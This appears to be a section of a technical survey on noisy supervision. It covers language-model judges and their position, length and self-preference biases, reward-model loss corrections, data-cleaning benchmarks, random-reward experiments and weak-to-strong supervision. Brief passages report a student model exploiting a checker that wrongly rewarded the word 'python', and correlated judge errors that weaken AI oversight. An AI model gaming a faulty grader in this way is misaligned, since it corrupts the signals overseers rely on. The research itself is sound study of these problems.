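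## What changes when the labeler is a judge of quality?

Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no answer key, so developers ask a judge which of two answers is better. These judgments are hard for student models to learn from, as the earlier experiments on ChatGPT's preference data showed.

### From verdicts to a reward model

A developer samples two answers to the same prompt, and the judge picks one. The dataset stores the prompt with the chosen and the rejected answer. The developer trains a *reward model*, a language model that outputs a score instead of text, on many such records. The developer can use the scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several answers. The developer can also use the same records to train a new judge, which reads both answers, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict.

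Reward models usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

If *d* is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, the training loss is

L(d) = −ln σ(d)

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge with this loss. The loss is 0.13 at *d* = 2, where the model gives the recorded verdict an 88% chance, and 2.13 at *d* = −2.

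Now suppose the judge's verdict flips with probability *e*, whatever the pair. The correction by Natarajan and colleagues, described earlier, also works for pairs. With equal flip rates it becomes

corrected loss = [(1 − e)L(d) − eL(−d)] / (1 − 2e)

and because L(−d) = L(d) + d, this simplifies to

corrected loss = L(d) − [e/(1 − 2e)]d

At a flip rate of 20%, the correction subtracts *d*/3 from the ordinary loss, where *d* is the score of the answer the labeler preferred minus the score of the other answer. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, a correct verdict has a corrected loss of −0.54 and a flipped one has a corrected loss of 2.79. Four correct verdicts and one flipped one average 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct verdict.

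The corrected loss falls without limit as *d* grows. A large model that can fit each pair separately will therefore push the two scores ever further apart, even where the verdict was flipped. The forward version, −ln[(1 − e)σ(d) + eσ(−d)], avoids this. At a flip rate of 20%, it assigns every recorded verdict a probability of at least 20%, so the loss on any single verdict is at most 1.61.

Both versions assume that a better answer exists and that the flip rate is the same for every pair. Real verdicts often violate one or both assumptions.

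### Slips, disagreements and biases

Papers on preference data use the word "noise" for three different things. The first is random error, such as misreading an answer. The second is disagreement between judges who want different things. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe two appropriate replies, one offering practical help and the other sympathy. They assume that one of the replies is truly preferred, so votes for the other count as noise. This may be reasonable for a company that must choose one style for everybody, but people who prefer the other reply have not made a mistake. The third is bias, a systematic error in which the judge responds to something other than quality, such as length.

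Many filters drop verdicts that disagree with the majority. The invented example below shows what such a filter does to ten verdicts on each of three pairs.

| Pair of answers | Verdicts before filtering | Verdicts after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Right date or wrong date | 9 for the right date, 1 slip | 9 for the right date |
| Practical help or sympathy | 6 for help, 4 for sympathy | 6 for help |
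| Short and correct or long and wrong | 2 for the correct answer, 8 for the long one | 8 for the long one |

The filter removes the slip, but it also removes the disagreement, which changes what the reward model learns. A six-to-four split corresponds to a modest score difference of ln(6/4), or 0.41, while unanimous verdicts push the scores as far apart as training allows. On the third pair, the filter discards the only two correct verdicts. The verdicts on each pair now agree perfectly, but accuracy across the two pairs that have a right answer falls from 11 in 20 to 9 in 17.

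Most datasets have only one verdict per pair, so filters compare it with a model's prediction rather than with other verdicts on that pair. The prediction works like a vote among the verdicts on similar pairs and has the same effects.

### What language-model judges get wrong

Some judges favour the option in a particular position. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asked small language models to choose between an intact story and a scrambled one. Four of the five judges that had gone through further training mostly answered "A" whichever story came first, so their accuracy was near chance. Judges also chose longer stories more often after further training.

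Style can also sway judges. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), models asked to pick the better continuation of a text tended to choose the one that felt more complete over the one that fitted the context. Llama-3.1-8B was right on only 45% to 56% of the pairs, depending on the type of text.

A third bias is that judges favour their own answers. In *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026), models compared their own answers with those of stronger models, and their verdicts matched the true answers only 25% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. As described earlier, judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

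Position bias is the easiest of these to correct. A developer can run the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and discard verdicts that change. Randomizing the order alone also helps. A reward model scores each answer separately, without information about the order, so it cannot learn the bias and the resulting errors act as random noise in training. Length and style biases are harder to correct because length and style are part of the answer. A reward model can learn to score them, and swapping the order does not expose the bias.

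### Cleaning real preference data

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of cleaning methods. Yeh and Li applied 13 methods to four widely used preference datasets without injecting errors, so any errors came from the original human and language-model judges. They then trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the chatbot's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model.

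Five of the methods select data by other signs of quality, such as the complexity of the prompt. The other eight look for wrong verdicts in four ways and then either remove or flip them:

- One language model, GPT-4o, scores both answers.
- Eight reward models train on the dataset itself, and the method targets the verdicts they contradict most.
- Six public reward models vote, and the method targets verdicts that a majority rejects.
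- The same six vote, but the method targets only verdicts that all of them reject.

The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained chatbots' answers. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
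| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Models trained on the dataset, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Models trained on the dataset, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority of six, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing usually worked better than flipping. For the five methods with both versions, removal scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons. Flipping beat no cleaning in only 3 of 20.

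The dispute condition explains part of this, since flipping helps only if more than half of the flipped verdicts were wrong. Yeh and Li found another reason by inspecting 50 HelpSteer2 examples that the majority vote had rejected. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and both answers were generic or made up. The chatbot would learn little from either verdict on such a pair, so dropping the pair is best.

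Removal by majority vote was the only method that scored higher than no cleaning on all four datasets. It also raised the score in 30 of 32 tests with eight training algorithms, and in 11 of 16 tests with four other base models. But it uses outside information, because the six public reward models were trained on other preference data. The scores also come from a reward model, which may rate responses the way the committee does. Without true labels, Yeh and Li could not measure how many of the removed verdicts were wrong.

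The comparison slightly favored the methods that remove a fixed share of the data, because Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of each dataset and reported the best result. They recommend removing 20% to 30%, but the share with the best average score varied widely. On UltraFeedback, using the models trained on the dataset to remove any of these shares was worse than removing nothing.

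### Reward models and injected errors

Researchers can measure how well a method recovers the original labels by injecting errors into them. Two methods from largely the same group were tested this way, both on single answers labeled good or bad rather than on pairs of answers.

*SelectiveRM* filters labels using optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The method matches each labeled answer with the reward model's predictions for similar answers. The mismatch is larger if the texts differ or if the label contradicts the prediction. It keeps only the share of the data that matches best, and the remaining labels do not affect training. The best share to keep was roughly one minus the noise rate, much as in co-teaching.

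In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped labels in three datasets and compared SelectiveRM with plain training and 15 other methods for noisy labels. They measured R², the share of the variation in the original test labels that the model's scores explain. A model that always predicts the average label has an R² of 0. On HelpSteer, R² was 0.087 with plain training, 0.308 with SelectiveRM and 0.275 with the next best method. SelectiveRM's lead over the next best method was smaller on UltraFeedback (0.005) and PKU-SafeRLHF (0.020).

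*CleanRM* corrects the loss instead of removing data, and it needs trusted labels. One network estimates two flip rates for every answer: the chance that a good label was changed to bad, and the chance of the reverse. The network learns these rates by making the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar answers. The reward model then trains with the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, using the rates estimated for each answer.

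The CleanRM experiments kept 5% of the training labels as trusted ones and flipped some of the others, at rates that varied from answer to answer. They compared CleanRM with 20 other methods, including SelectiveRM. The table shows R² for some of them. TrainRef, the strongest competitor, also uses the trusted labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
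| Co-teaching | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate rate for each answer accounts for much of the gain. The improvement also extended to chatbots. Reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF were used to train Qwen3-8B, which then scored 0.665 for safety on the HarmBench test when the reward model had plain training, 0.749 when it was trained with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM.

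These results are weak evidence about a judge's biases. A separate reward model's predictions set the injected flip rates, so the rates followed a pattern that a network given the same texts can learn. More importantly, the experiments treat the datasets' original labels as true. A language model supplied the original ratings in UltraFeedback. If it favoured long answers, a reward model that reproduced this bias perfectly would get a perfect score. Pan and colleagues caution that SelectiveRM may fail when errors follow systematic patterns that look like correct labels.

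They also used confident learning to estimate how noisy the original datasets are. It flagged 1% to 6% of the labels in the three datasets above, 39% in Anthropic-HH and 48% in SHP, another set of human preferences. Many of the flags probably mark disagreements between people or mistakes by the filter's own model, since two-way labels would be almost worthless if 48% of them were wrong.

### Noise from automatic graders

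A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of the final answer. Experts rarely have time to label millions of steps, so developers often use an automatic grader. The grader runs a language model several times to finish the solution from a given step, and marks the step correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer.

This grader makes two kinds of mistake without researchers adding any noise. It approves a wrong step if the model later notices and repairs the error, and it rejects a correct step if the model fails further on. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately. First, a language-model judge reads the successful attempts and discounts those that repaired the step being graded. Then, over three rounds, a reward model trains on the labels and replaces those that differ strongly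 from its own scores.

The first remedy raised label accuracy only from 66.5% to 69.3% on steps that people had checked, but it had a much larger effect on the reward model. The table shows ProcessBench F1, which here balances accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The last column gives accuracy on mathematics problems when the reward model picked the best of eight solutions.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy, best of eight |
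|---|---|---|
| Automatic grader | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After discounting repaired steps | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After three rounds of relabeling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The removed mistakes were all approvals of wrong steps, which may explain why removing a few of them helped so much. On grade-school problems, the model's accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 33% to 56% after the first remedy and to 66% after the second.

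The final model still scored below GPT-4o, which reached an F1 of 61.9 as a judge without this training. A reward model of the same size trained on about twelve times as many examples reached 73.5. When used to choose among eight solutions, the final model did hardly better than picking their most common answer, which was right 75.8% of the time.

### Judges that surpass their labelers

A language model can improve as a judge by training on its own verdicts, if there is a separate way to tell which verdicts are right. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) built pairs of answers in which they knew in advance which answer should be better. For each instruction, a language model wrote a normal answer. It then wrote a similar but different instruction and a good answer to that one, which served as a poor answer to the original. The judge, which was Mixtral in the first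 round and Llama-3-70B after that, compared the two answers up to 15 times, and the researchers kept one chain of reasoning that ended in the right verdict. They trained Llama on these examples and repeated the process for five rounds.

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) did something similar for a judge of answers about images. They had the model insert errors into its own descriptions, such as a wrong colour or number. For questions with short answers, they paired the model's most common answer with a different one. They kept only verdicts that were right with the two answers shown in both orders. The table shows both judges' accuracy on pairs of answers, in percent.

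| Judge and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, RewardBench | 75.4 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3-70B, HelpSteer2 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, agreement with people on MT-Bench | 77.8 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, VL-RewardBench | 38.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, Multimodal RewardBench | 49.9 | 53.9 |

Llama-3-70B gained 13 points on RewardBench but only one point in agreement with people. Constructed pairs train a judge to detect the kinds of flaws researchers built in, such as an answer to the wrong question. This helps less when people choose between two reasonable answers. The image judge improved a lot on one test but finished only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Its developers also used the two test sets to decide when to stop training.

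Chu and colleagues extended the same idea to many rounds. In J-Zero, one model writes tasks, a second answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The judge learns to prefer the second model's answers to those of the task writer, which has no training in answering, and to prefer answers assembled from smaller subtasks to answers written in one go. It does not learn from its own scores. The answering model improved for at least ten rounds, while two comparison methods, one of them R-Zero, declined after two. J-Zero beat them by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on other tasks. But answers assembled from subtasks are probably longer as well as better, so the judge could also learn from these pairs to favour length.

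Labels made with access to the true answer can produce a larger gain. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter process reward model on questions about how switching off one gene affects another. The step labels came from a majority vote among a 32-billion-parameter judge, asked in three ways, and automatic graders built on smaller models. All the labelers had access to the true final answer. When the trained model chose the best of eight solutions, the average F1 was 68.5, compared with 50.7 when the 32-billion-parameter judge chose.

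The judge's choices were worse than a single solution from the answering model, which scored 55.1, so the judge almost certainly didn't know the true answers during the test. Access to the true answers in training was probably the student's main advantage. A student trained on labels from a 4-billion-parameter judge did just as well, at 68.6, which suggests the judge's size hardly mattered.

Chan and colleagues also tested a filter based on how much the labelers agreed, both on the step itself and on similar steps. On a type of cell not seen in training, a student trained on about 62% of the step labels had roughly the same F1 as one trained on all of them. The filter therefore reduced the training data needed, but did not make the student much more accurate.

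In each of these cases, training used information that the judge's verdicts did not contain, either the known order of a pair or the true final answer. There is much less evidence for tasks that have neither, such as open-ended medical advice. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) found no prospective clinical study that isolated the effect of replacing clinicians' labels with a judge's. It proposes training two otherwise identical models, one on each kind of label, and comparing them on measures that do not depend on the judge.

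### When judges make the same mistakes

Developers who lack true answers often rely on agreement between several judges. This agreement is stronger evidence when the judges make different mistakes. The table shows two judges who are each right on 80% of two-way comparisons.

| Comparisons both judges get wrong | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent mistakes) | 68% | 94% |
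| 15% | 90% | 83% |
| 20% (identical mistakes) | 100% | 80% |

As two judges' mistakes become more alike, the judges agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If their mistakes are identical, the second judge adds no information.

Language models seem to be moving in that direction. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured how much more often models give the same answers than expected from their accuracies alone. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Similar training data could be one reason.

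This weakens several of the methods above. The best committee in Yeh and Li's benchmark consisted of six reward models from the top of one leaderboard. If all six favour long answers, their vote removes correct verdicts for short ones. The labelers in the gene experiments all came from the Qwen3 family. Adding more judges of the same kind would make such votes look more certain without making them more accurate. A developer can measure the problem by comparing a sample of unanimous verdicts with trusted labels. If the judges' mistakes were independent, very few of those verdicts would be wrong.

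## How much of the gain did the student already have?

A student's score can exceed its labeler's for three reasons. The student may have learned a skill from the labels. It may have already had the skill, and the labels only brought it out, which researchers call *elicitation*. Or its pretraining text may have included the test questions and answers. Three controls help distinguish these cases.

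| Control | Skill learned from the labels | Skill the labels brought out | Answers remembered from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels replace the real ones | Gain disappears | Gain may partly remain | Gain may partly remain |
| Prompting only, no training | Little gain | Often much of the gain | Possibly some of the gain |
| New test questions | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |

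If a student improves when trained on random labels, the labels cannot have taught it the right answers, but a lack of improvement does not show that the student lacked the skill. Random yes-or-no labels, for example, do not indicate whether the task is to detect praise or sarcasm, so they could fail to bring out a skill that accurate labels bring out easily. Training on random labels works best as a control when the prompt already states the task and the student writes out its own solution, as in mathematics.

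### Rewards from a coin toss

Developers often train language models on mathematics by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the answer label. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then calculates for each solution

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

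and makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 solutions match the label, each of those has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has one of −0.58.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the true answers with much worse signals. Its main student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

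| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| The model's most common answer, only on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin toss produced 74% as much gain as true answers did. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, true answers added 15.3 points, and the random and wrong signals added 10.2 each. The gap was wider on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. The other signals changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

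Other model families did not show the same effect. OLMo2 models improved substantially only with true answers, and random or wrong rewards left Llama models about the same or made them worse. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, which improved with wrong answers, benefited less reliably from random rewards.

### What the coin toss brought out

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the gain.

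Prompting produced much of the same improvement. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every solution with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the same team, reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 19.4 points, about two thirds of the gain from training on true answers.

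Training can look more effective than it is if the starting score understates what the model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had understated the accuracy of the untrained model. In several cases, the trained model was less accurate than the untrained one under standard test settings. An untrained baseline, such as the one in the trust-function experiments, understates the model's prior ability if the prompt doesn't fully bring it out.

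Random rewards push every solution up as often as down, so it is less clear why they should favour the better style. Shao and colleagues attribute it to *clipping*, a feature of GRPO that limits how far an update can move the model. Suppose the limit is a 20% relative change. A word with a probability of 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and beyond either one, random rewards push the probability back on average. A word with a probability of 85% can fall below its lower limit of 68%, but it can never pass its upper limit of 102%. Random rewards therefore push such a word up on average, which strengthens whatever the model already tends to write.

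When the researchers switched clipping off, random rewards no longer brought a reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. Habits other than using Python also helped. Once solutions with Python earned nothing, rewarding the required format stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still worked as well as before on MATH-500. Training may also have strengthened the habit of avoiding repetition.

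### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose instead that the model remembered the benchmark. They cut off each test question partway through and had the model continue it. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B saw only the first 40% of a question about which roots of 2²⁴ are whole numbers. It completed the question word for word and gave the right answer. The table shows how often models reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing the first 60%.

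| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. The model had almost certainly seen many MATH-500 questions, but this does not show how much of the gain from random rewards came from memory.

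To find out, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Answers earned partial credit for being close, because the model almost never got every decimal right. With rewards based on the true answers, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on five-step problems mostly vanished on ten-step ones.

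Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment does not fully support this. Long calculations with many decimals differ from competition problems, and writing Python without running it helps little with such calculations. Random rewards could have failed on them because the model had no suitable habit to strengthen.

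Later evidence is mixed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, and none in Llama or OLMo. But it also lists Minerva Math as one of the two tests where random and wrong rewards changed accuracy most, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete hardly any Minerva questions. On LiveMathBench the gains were small, and the same questions improved whether rewards were correct, wrong or random, which the paper attributes to latent ability. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the numbers in benchmark questions changed, so it had learned more than a list of answers. Memory and elicitation probably both contributed to the gain on MATH-500, but none of these studies measures how much each contributed.

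### Random rewards on new problems

Random rewards can also help on new problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two published training checkpoints (saved versions) of the model OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. One version came from the end of general pretraining. The other had also seen 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of *mid-training*, a later stage with more high-quality and task-focused text. Each version wrote a set of solutions, a coin toss assigned the rewards, and both versions trained on both sets.

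| Solutions written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Accuracy of the best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The test problems were new, so the model could not have memorised their answers. In a further experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens. A somewhat later version of the model rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems with an ordinary instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% without it.

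The best runs show impressive gains, but the average gain is much smaller. Random rewards can push a model towards or away from a useful habit, and nobody could have picked out the best runs without true answers. A developer who trains 16 models and keeps the one that scores best on a labeled test set has used those labels to select the model.

These results also count against the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which rejects clipping as the cause. In Mao and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that a more accurate model suffers less because it writes fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded at random. But in the experiment above, both versions trained on identical solutions and rewards, and the later one still gained more. Some of the difference must therefore come from what the model had already learned.

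### A model's own majority answers

In the first table of results, the model's own most common answers were nearly as useful as the true ones. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a training method. The student answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and solutions that match it earn a reward. The labels change as the student improves. The method trains on the test questions, but without their answers. The figures below are accuracies in percent, before and after training. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

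| Student | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The first labels come from the untrained student's own majority vote, and the trained student surpassed that vote. On AMC, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training were over 20 points more accurate than its majority vote among 16 answers before training. A student that only copied the first majority answers could not have exceeded their accuracy.

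Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish solutions and present answers properly. Before training, the 1.5B model was less accurate on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels (25.9%) than on the second hardest (32.5%), which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. On the easiest level, training raised its accuracy to 71.2% and shortened its average solution from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

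Zuo and colleagues also explain why wrong labels did not prevent the model from improving. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong label and correctly received no reward. The 92% figure makes the rewards look more useful than they are. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten solutions give 12 three times, 7 once and six other wrong answers once each. The label is 12, and six of the ten rewards are right, but training reinforces the three solutions that gave 12 and discourages the only correct one.

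More votes do not correct a model's systematic errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the error into chance variation, which shrinks with more samples, and bias, which would remain even with unlimited samples. The bias generally cannot be detected without outside supervision, so their method only limits the harm from chance variation. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that the majority can reflect a systematic error, especially on complex problems. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict agreement, but this requirement does not catch systematic errors.

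Reports also differ on how widely the method works. Zuo and colleagues found gains on most Llama and Mistral models they tried. Shao and colleagues tested the method on ten models and found that it worked consistently for Qwen models but often brought no gain in other families.

### How many wrong answer labels can training tolerate?

Unlike in ordinary classification, a wrong answer label here can mislead a student only if the student sometimes produces the same wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label *active* if the student sometimes produces it and *inactive* if the student never does. When the label is inactive, all of the student's solutions earn 0, so they all have the same advantage and the student learns nothing from that problem.

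They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems with different shares of wrong labels. They also tested a relabeling method that replaces a label with the student's majority answer only when the share of solutions giving that answer has been rising during training and the answer matches the most frequent majority answer so far. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics tests. The untrained student scored 24.8.

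| Labels that are wrong | Inactive, plain training | Inactive, relabeled | Active, plain training | Active, relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With 50% active noise, the student's majority answers on the training problems were eventually right more than 60% of the time, so the student surpassed its labels even before relabeling. Relabeling raised this to over 80%. But much of the improvement on the tests may have come from drawing out ability the student already had. The label-free majority method of Zuo and colleagues scored 36.9 in the same comparison, slightly more than plain training on labels of which half were wrong. Relabeling did better than either by combining the given labels with the student's own answers.

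With half the labels wrong and active, small-loss filtering lowered average accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1%, below the untrained student's accuracy. Keeping a random selection of problems instead gave 34.8%. In this kind of training, a small loss often means that the student's solutions were all correct or all wrong, so the filter keeps problems from which the student can learn little.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, are more pessimistic about noise. They rechecked the supposedly wrong labels from *Spurious Rewards* and excluded the 16.4% that matched a plausible correct answer. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had missed equivalent ways of writing the same answer. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower when trained on the remaining wrong labels than when trained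 on true ones, compared with 5 points lower in the original experiment. Training on these wrong labels worked no better than rewarding the required format, and training on random numbers as labels made the model worse than it was before training.

With half the labels wrong, five improved algorithms, including a forward correction that used the exact noise rates, still finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on true labels. This result weakens the claim that wrong labels are almost as good as right ones, but it supports the idea that much of the gain does not depend on correct labels.

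Zhu and Kang found similar losses with human errors. They checked 600 examples of database queries and corrected the 62% that were wrong. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Other experiments found much more tolerance for wrong rewards. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a study by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped. Qwen's very low starting score suggests that much of its gain was again in presenting answers.

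Gupta and Joshi attribute many of the conflicting results to differences in the type of error. Random errors shrink the learning signal by the same factor as in binary classification, so when 40% of labels are flipped, the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. A systematic error that the student can exploit is much worse. When a checker wrongly rewarded solutions containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The wrong labels in Zhu and Kang's main experiment were also systematic, since they were the model's own mistakes.

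### Is bringing out an ability enough?

A developer who wants a model to solve mathematics problems may not care whether it learned how from the labels or already knew. Burns and colleagues defend weak supervision by arguing that if a strong model already understands a task, its supervisor only has to show it which task to do. Even a labeler who makes many random errors can do that.

This defence requires evidence that the student already had the ability. One test is to count the problems the untrained student solves in at least one of several attempts. Zhu and Kang found that wrong labels raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within several attempts, by up to 6.1 points. True labels raised both measures. Wrong labels therefore made the model more reliable on some problems it could already solve, while true labels also extended the range of problems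 it could solve. If a better prompt gives the same improvement, the developer does not need the labels.

The defence does not help with remembered benchmark answers, which are useless on new problems. It also fails when the labels point to the wrong ability, such as reading sarcasm literally.

Elicitation may also be easier in today's experiments than in the cases that matter most for supervising advanced AI. Pretraining text contains many human answers to questions about grammar, sentiment, science and school mathematics, so a weak labeler's labels can direct a student towards answers like those in its pretraining text. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Pretraining text would lack such examples for a task that no human can do well, and the ability might be harder to elicit even if the model had it.

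Experiments by Mao and colleagues suggest that this difference could be large. With the same solutions and the same random rewards, the OLMo version that had seen a little task-focused text gained 5 to 8 times as much on average as the version that had not. To test weak supervision for superhuman tasks, researchers would need a skill that the student has acquired without seeing human answers of the same quality.

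## Do large gains survive new data and larger models?

In the original weak-to-strong experiments, plain training on preference data recovered about a tenth of the performance gap. In April 2026, researchers working with the AI company Anthropic reported recovering 97% of the gap on a similar task, using methods that AI agents had developed. They also tried some of the methods on other tasks and on a production model.

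In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, as the labeler and Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion, as the student. The models had three tasks: judging which of two chat replies is better, whether a math solution is correct, and whether a program is correct. Each task had an in-distribution test, drawn from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution test, which used other datasets or harder problems.

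| Task | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | Easy to medium TACO problems | Harder TACO problems |

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR on chat preference was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, proposing ideas, training students and sharing their findings. They reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had no test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR each time.

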